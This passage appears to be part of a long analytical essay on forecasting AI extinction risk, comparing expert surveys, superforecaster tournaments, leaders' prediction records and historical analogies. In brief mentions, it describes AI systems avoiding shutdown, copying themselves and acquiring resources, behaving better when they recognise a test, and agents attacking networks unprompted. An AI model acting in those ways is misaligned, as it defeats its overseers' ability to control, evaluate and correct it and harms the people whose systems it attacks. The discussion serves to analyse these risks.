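Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

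Field suggests that much of the scepticism among AI experts may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, an observer should give more weight to the opinion of the worried minority, who would resemble doctors aware of a drug interaction that their colleagues never studied.

But people may have been worried before they learned the terms. Those who fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than those who find the idea silly. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than average, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Eight safety researchers could also account for part of the pattern, since they know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job.

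An experiment in the same survey could in principle separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance explained the scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against Field's explanation, though people learn little from five minutes of reading. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

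Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Some people must have agreed with both statements, so the respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. A person can think the risks are exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about them.

### What a survey can establish

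Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in a confidential survey don't gain customers or investors by doing so. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers believe there is a real chance of catastrophe. The 2016 survey is especially useful because OpenAI was only months old and Anthropic did not exist, so the respondents' worry can't have come from those companies' later publicity, although other people had been giving similar warnings for years.

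Academics have interests too. Most of the respondents build AI or apply it and have a reason to play the danger down, since a public that feared the technology might cut their funding. Specialists in AI risk have the opposite incentive, because their grants depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Most of these specialists work outside the leading companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 272 of them. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at a company building the most advanced models.

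Surveys can't show that any of these people are right, since researchers can share a mistake and few of them have practised forecasting. That is a reason to ask skilled forecasters as well.

### Forecasters and experts argue it out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded people for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what others would forecast.

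The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The medians were 2.13% and 12% for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Both groups were much less worried than Hubinger, whose figure is higher than the experts' and covers ten years instead of 78. But both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. About four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, so they were not a random sample of people who understand AI.

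To find out why people continued to disagree, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023, and published the results in 2024. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

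The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics mainly expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, and they wanted stronger evidence before accepting an extreme claim.

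This helps explain why arguments about AI seldom end. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried person who puts it at 20% may make almost the same predictions about what anyone could observe in the next few years. Each can then fit what happens into the view they already hold.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
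| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |

The last two rows should not be read as a survey, because the institute chose those people for their opinions.

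The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and strong forecasters ("superforecasters"). It mostly asks them how quickly AI will advance and how it will affect society. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the April and May 2026 round, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists estimated when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly mental occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

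Dates like these limit how high a ten-year estimate of extinction risk can be. Suppose a panellist thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 10% chance of killing everyone within the same ten years. The panellist's estimate for the decade is then 2%. Hubinger could agree with the panellist about how dangerous superintelligence is and still reach a figure several times higher, because he expects it sooner.

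The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was resolved the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most.

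### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know the technology as well as anybody, but they disagree about whether it might kill everyone. Hinton's usual figure is 10 to 20%. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero.

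Hinton has had no AI product to sell since he left Google, but his reputation as a founder of the field who regrets his work brings him audiences that few retired professors get. In 2024 he said that he would put the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning, but gave a lower number because other people thought the risk was smaller. His estimate of 10 to 20% is therefore partly an average of his colleagues' opinions, so an observer who counts it alongside theirs counts some of those opinions twice.

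In 2025 Bengio, a professor in Montreal, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI. Its donors presumably give because they share his fears. But he had publicly voiced alarm two years earlier, so the nonprofit looks like a result of his worry rather than its cause.

LeCun has the clearest financial interest of the three. His start-up is building an alternative to language models, and it benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end and that advanced AI will be safe. But his opinion, like Bengio's, came before the funding. None of the three seems to have chosen his view to suit his funding, so an observer is left with a real disagreement between people of equal standing.

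An outsider can later join an AI company, as Paul Christiano did. Alexander counts Christiano, who had left OpenAI, among the independent voices and quotes him as seeing a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026, as Axios reported, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He had held such views for years before joining the board, so his earlier statements are still those of an outsider, but he now shares responsibility for what OpenAI does.

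### What independent testers have confirmed

METR and the UK AI Security Institute test the models themselves, which gives more direct evidence than opinion polls or endorsements by famous people. They have confirmed several of the facts that the warnings rest on, including OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, the recent acceleration of AI progress, and the strongest models' ability to break into simulated company networks without human help.

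An observer can therefore set aside the suspicion that the companies made these things up. METR is a nonprofit and the institute is part of the British government, so neither profits when a model looks dangerous. But they are not fully independent, since both need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and METR began as a project of the alignment nonprofit that Christiano founded.

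The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has wider backing, but it summarises existing research and contains no original tests. Bengio chaired it, and staff from the institute served in its secretariat, so somebody who already counts Bengio's opinion and the institute's tests should give the report only a little extra weight.

The confirmed facts fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone. To do that, a system would need the ability to do enormous damage while the world fought back. It would also have to use that ability against people, continue after governments noticed, and reach everyone. Testers have good evidence that models can carry out serious cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face case shows that agents sometimes attack without being told to. Testers have far less evidence about whether a system could defeat a determined human response, and they have no safe way to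 test this.

A reassuring test result would also have limits. A model that fails to break into a network this year may succeed next year, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Testers are most useful for checking warnings about the near future. They could check Amodei's worry about a botnet by building a closed network, releasing a swarm of agents into it and counting the computers the agents capture, but they have no comparable way to check Hubinger's 10% estimate.

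## How well insiders, forecasters and sceptics have predicted AI so far

Nobody can yet check Hubinger's 10%, but company leaders, forecasters and sceptics have all made shorter-range predictions about AI, and many of the deadlines have passed. Anyone can compare those predictions with what happened, without knowing how a language model works.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The superforecasters and experts who argued about extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also answered more practical questions. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

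| Test | What AI had to do | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, against the experts' 24.6%. An observer can divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' to get a likelihood ratio. This ratio was 3.7 for the olympiad result and between 2.2 and 3.5 for the other three. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. But all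 four scores rose together because language models in general improved faster than expected. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

The AI experts may also have been lucky in their choice of field. Climate specialists in the same tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields the experts expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did, but this optimism made them more accurate only on AI. Their better score on AI could therefore come from enthusiasm as much as from insight.

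Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither групп's members beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

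The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so an observer cannot use these scores to decide whose p(doom) to adopt. However, the comparison was unlikely to reveal a link even if one existed, because most of the questions were not about AI and participants' overall scores differed little between groups. On the four AI tests alone, the more accurate group was also the more worried one, but with only two groups that could easily be a coincidence.

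Researchers who publish on AI have a longer record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates they gave in an early survey for milestones such as winning at poker. They had put six too early and six too late, usually by a small margin. Researchers were much further off on one milestone in the survey of late 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

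### Company leaders and their critics

Todd, who has long argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The public and the superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it somewhat. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. When a leader promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

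The leaders' most famous predictions look worse than that. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small public scorecard whose verdicts are checked by two AI models. By 4 September it had reached verdicts on five well-known forecasts and judged four of them wrong, including one each by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

Predictions often become famous because they failed, so a comparison needs a rule for choosing them. A reasonable rule is to include only public statements that come from company leaders or their best-known critics and give a checkable date or definite limit. The eight predictions below meet this rule, but many others would too.

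| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, but true of some companies by mid-2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
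| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2030 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Never | Wrong by 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance on GPT-4 and no cure for models' false statements | End of 2024 | Mostly right |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No human-level AI, and agents unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Right |
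| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | The idea that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong by September 2026 |

The leaders missed all three deadlines that have passed. Their critics did well at predicting what would not happen within a year, but badly at predicting what was out of reach. Part of the critics' success came easily, since anyone who predicts each year that human-level AI will not arrive that year will be wrong at most once.

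Counting hits and misses also hides how large the errors were. The agents Altman predicted arrived late, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. At that company, at least, Altman was off by months, while the researchers who expected a famous mathematical proof in 2054 were off by 28 years. An observer who wants to know how soon to expect something should give more weight to the size of the errors than to the number of misses.

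The scorecard's one hit, which credits Yudkowsky with predicting the olympiad gold medal in a bet with Paul Christiano, has a similar problem. When they made the bet in 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or a little more, and Christiano at 8%. Both thought it unlikely. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of AI over Christiano's by a ratio of only about 2.

Amodei's prediction about code is hard to grade because he did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic, where programmers had the best tools and strong reasons to use them. Most programmers elsewhere were far behind. Insiders may often make this mistake of assuming that what is happening in their own office will soon happen everywhere.

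His prediction about jobs has until 2030 to come true. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, which is consistent with his prediction. But when a workforce is growing fast, the number of junior hires can rise even as their share falls. Todd notes that AI has so far had no large effect on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected.

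Amodei's warning about a botnet is also a company leader's prediction with a timeframe. If Todd's rule of thumb applies to it, a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet would arrive between March 2027 and September 2029, rather than within the six to twelve months Amodei gave. Todd derived the rule from claims about progress in general, so it may not hold for cyberattacks, where defenders also improve. Still, an observer can use it to adjust the timeframe while taking the warning seriously.

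### How the dates moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has publicly revised its forecasts more often than almost anyone. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team's own best guesses were later than 2027 and moved later still over the following months. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower," Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

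In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than they predicted.

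The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, bringing forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The large change came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected that by the end of 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down, although they urged the companies to do so. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

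Their main reason was METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI's contribution had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August their forecasting model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They had not yet worked out why the model failed. METR's figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

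A forecaster who revises in both directions is at least responding to evidence. If someone's dates always move in the same direction, they should have expected the next change and made it already. But forecasters who moved their dates this far in three months could move them back just as far by the spring, so an observer should treat 2027 as provisional.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in the same month Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If Sentinel relied on METR's assessment too, the two revisions together provide little more evidence than one would.

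The expert panel's median dates of 2050 and 2047 are much later than these groups' dates. Different definitions might explain some of the gap, but the AI Futures Project expects its version of AI decades sooner even though that version is harder to build in most respects. It must beat the top experts, while the panel's must outdo nine in ten professionals in each occupation for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of its arriving by 2050 at 40%.

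The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's speed-up. One of its shorter-term forecasts looked too low even before the survey closed. Panellists estimated how long a programming task AI could finish four times out of five by the end of 2026. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

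Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. Those in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. By 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour programming tasks in 2028, two years earlier than its experts expected. An observer may therefore no longer need to correct superforecasters' predictions for being too slow.

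AI company staff expect faster progress than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A month later OpenAI solved the fluid-flow problem, which makes the staff look better informed. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the solution was a discovery of comparable standing.

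The two groups differed even more about their own work. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. This gap is poor evidence of who is right about AI, because both groups could be right about their own jobs. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while the American workforce includes nurses and roofers. The survey also doesn't show how many of the staff expect a catastrophe, since someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery and look forward to it.

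### From speed to danger

Hubinger's forecast requires superintelligence to be deadly as well as to arrive soon. Suppose an observer starts, as the cautious panellist did, with a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 10% chance that, if it does, it kills everyone in that time. The total risk is then 2%. If the observer raises the 20% to 60% because insiders have better predicted the speed of progress, the total becomes 6%. Even if the observer were certain that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, the total would be only 10%, unless they also changed their estimate of how dangerous it would be.

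The speed of AI progress is some reason to change that estimate. The sceptics who spent eight weeks debating with worried forecasters in 2023 were calm largely because they expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. If AI improves as fast as METR's assessment suggests, they have less reason to be calm, though people might still respond quickly to a danger that frightened them.

But someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and see no danger in it. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that within five years AI would do well on every test people take, and AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction of that kind as on track. Huang is one of the least worried people in the industry. If he turned out to be right, that would show he understood how fast AI was improving, just as it would for Kokotajlo, but the two men draw opposite conclusions about where that progress leads.

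Predicting what a technology can do is also easier than predicting its effects. In 2016 Hinton, who then worked partly for Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. Software learned to read many kinds of scan well, but the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and hospitals were still short of them in 2025. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks but knew much less about hospitals. A forecast of extinction similarly depends on how governments, armies and companies behave, as well as on what the machines can do.

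The companies' warnings about misuse are the closest thing to a track record on predicting danger, and their accuracy has been mixed. OpenAI overestimated the harm from GPT-2, while Anthropic was roughly right about Mythos Preview.

An observer who waits ten years without a disaster will learn almost nothing about which forecasts of extinction were right. If one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%, both expect humanity to survive. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 0.999 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1.

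Forecasts of intermediate steps can separate them sooner. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, and by the end of that year more than four of Hubinger's ten years will have passed. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will agree by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views on extinction, this time using predictions made up to eight years ahead.

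## Which past cases are the right comparison?

Forecasts about AI cannot yet distinguish a 10% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk, so many people judge the warnings by history. Someone who compares Hubinger's warning with failed prophecies will probably dismiss it, but may be alarmed if they compare it with early research on cigarettes.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rate differs between them. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption was to live to sixty-one. Most Englishmen of fifty would, but most people with consumption would not. An insurer with enough records could look up Englishmen of fifty who had consumption. Nobody can do this for AI, because no past case combines its main features. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents for an AI catastrophe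 "or even close analogies".

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of loose analogies. The estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of cases. The table shows some of his averages.

| Class | Bad outcome | Average rate over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Human extinction | 0.005% |
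| AI accidents so far | An accident that kills everyone, by extrapolation | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% |
| Inventions that people might have feared | Human extinction | 3.9% |
| Newly capable species | Extinction of another species | 6.7% |

An observer who averages the classes must still choose how to average them. Freitas-Groff's ordinary average across them is about 4%, more than a hundred times his geometric mean of about 0.03%, which gives very small numbers more influence. Suppose, for example, that one class implies a risk of 10% and another 0.001%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, and their geometric mean is 0.1%.

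### Predictions of the end of the world

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. According to Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a LessWrong user called taw wanted to dismiss the idea of a technological singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman AI, because beliefs in the coming of a new world had never come true.

A record of no successes doesn't justify an estimate of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It starts by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is

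(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 failed prophecies, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/102, or about 1%. After 1,000 failures, it is about 0.1%.

Laplace's rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance of success, which is not true of doomsday predictions. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers finally settled on 22 October 1844. The failure of that prediction was strong evidence against Miller's method of reading Daniel, but it had no bearing on whether people can control a machine more intelligent than they are.

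The record of failed prophecies can make an observer less impressed by the sincerity of Anthropic's staff, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a hundred villagers have each dreamt of a flood that never came, and then an engineer reports a crack in the dam. The dreams aren't evidence about the crack, but they show that people in the village readily believe in floods, which is a reason to ask the engineer for measurements.

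Failed predictions by scientists are a closer comparison. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million. Ehrlich pointed to a real mechanism, a population growing faster than its food supply, but he underestimated how much new crops and fertiliser would raise harvests. His case supports critics who think AI insiders underestimate how well people will adapt.

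Some predicted disasters don't happen because people heed the warning, so anyone who counts only the disasters that happened would mistake those warnings for false alarms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists found a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to phase out the gases, and the layer has begun to recover.

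Even a careful count of past predictions of extinction would find none that came true, because nobody would survive to record one. Suppose the people on each of 1,000 isolated islands build ten machines, and each machine has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its island. About 349 islands would still have people at the end (0.9^10 is about 0.35), and only a visitor from outside could count the other 651. The records on each island with survivors would show ten machines and no disasters, just as they would if the machines had been harmless.

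Philosophers disagree about whether the islanders' survival is evidence that their machines were harmless. Some say it is, because the islanders were more likely to survive if the machines were harmless. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/0.35, or about 2.9, in favour of harmless machines. Others say it isn't, because the survivors could not have observed anything else. Both sides can use evidence from disasters that leave witnesses. If dangers able to kill everyone were common, people would probably also have recorded many disasters that killed a large part of humanity.

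### Powerful new technologies

No invention has ended humanity, and no single technology has killed even a tenth of it within a few years. The second fact is better evidence, because a disaster of that size would have left survivors to record it.

To estimate a probability from this history, Freitas-Groff picked out the inventions on a timeline that somebody could plausibly have feared would cause extinction. His figures imply 81, in nine categories. He used a relative of Laplace's rule that assumes the true rate is probably close to either 0 or 100%, and so gives 1/(2*n* + 2) after *n* harmless cases.

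| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invention | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A category of inventions | 9 | 9.1% | 5% |

Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1.2% or 9.1% from the same history, depending on whether, for example, ten kinds of bomb count as ten cases or one. Freitas-Groff thinks even his lower figures are probably too high, because both rules start at 50% before any evidence and ignore humanity's hundreds of thousands of years of survival. He also calculated how dangerous such inventions could be without making the record very surprising. With only nine independent cases, a true risk of 40% per category would still have left a 1% chance of getting through all nine.

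The record is also incomplete. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and could still kill a large part of humanity, so it is too early to count them among the harmless inventions.

A more basic objection is that earlier inventions were tools. A bomb doesn't pick its own target or hide from people who want to dismantle it. Those who fear superintelligence think it could choose its own targets and evade people trying to shut it down, so they find little reassurance in the safety record of tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain under human control, as electricity did, so they consider that record directly relevant. The disagreement is about how AI works, so an observer can't settle it by counting past inventions more carefully.

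### Companies that hid a danger

Tobacco, oil and leaded petrol are popular comparisons because people inside those industries knew about dangers that the companies denied.

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American cigarette makers announced in hundreds of newspapers that there was no proof of a link. In 1963 a lawyer for another tobacco company wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including the lawyer's, told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was addictive.

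From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues found that 63 to 83% of those forecasts had been accurate. In public, the company stressed for years that climate science was uncertain.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. By early 1923 he had to stop work to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, after workers at a New Jersey plant making the compound had hallucinated and died, Midgley washed his hands in it and breathed its vapour in front of reporters to persuade them that it was safe. Drivers went on burning leaded petrol for most of the century, and the lead harmed children's brains.

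In all three industries the private knowledge was right and the public reassurance was false. But historians know these cases well because the products did harm, so the cases are a biased sample of insiders' fears. Laplace's rule, which doesn't correct for that bias, would turn three out of three into an 80% chance that the next group of worried insiders is right. Suppose 50 companies each privately feared that their product was harmful, and ten were right. Injured customers would sue those ten, and the courts would make them hand over their files. Historians would then find ten worried companies that were all correct, although the true rate was only 20%.

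Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced the danger themselves. A list of companies that hid dangers contains no public warnings, so it can't show how often such warnings are right. It is a better reason to distrust AI companies that say their technology is safe. It is also a reason to compare what a company tells the public with what its employees say in private, as Musk's lawsuit allowed people to do with OpenAI.

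The insiders in these industries also had measurements. Teague had studies of patients, Exxon's scientists had records of temperature and carbon dioxide, and Midgley had noticed the effects on his own lungs. Anthropic's staff have similar evidence that their models have broken into outside systems, but none that AI could cause human extinction.

### Scientists who warned about their own field

AI researchers who fear their own work have a few predecessors, and physicists' fear in 1942 is the most similar in scale. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which could start a chain reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe estimated the chance was very low. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, another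 of the project's leaders, and they agreed the question needed more work.

Physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote a secret report showing that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with a purpose-built accelerator and found it even less likely than Teller's team had assumed, so the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was unfounded.

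The precise figure often repeated for the risk that the physicists accepted is unreliable. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told her he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus gives the limit in Buck's article as three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Bethe later said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

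*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4. The physicists ended their 1946 report by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and also called for more research. Häggström writes as though the physicists had their report before the test, but they wrote it a year later. This slightly strengthens his point that they went ahead before the question was settled.

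The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the AI researchers are right. The physicists had equations for the danger and grew less worried as they calculated. They could also measure the reaction in a laboratory without any risk to the atmosphere. AI researchers have no such equations, and nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would escape. Even with good equations, scientists can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

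The physicist Leo Szilard's fear of nuclear weapons proved correct. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By 1934 Szilard had patented the nuclear chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives, according to AI Impacts, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their results, but a team in Paris published anyway.

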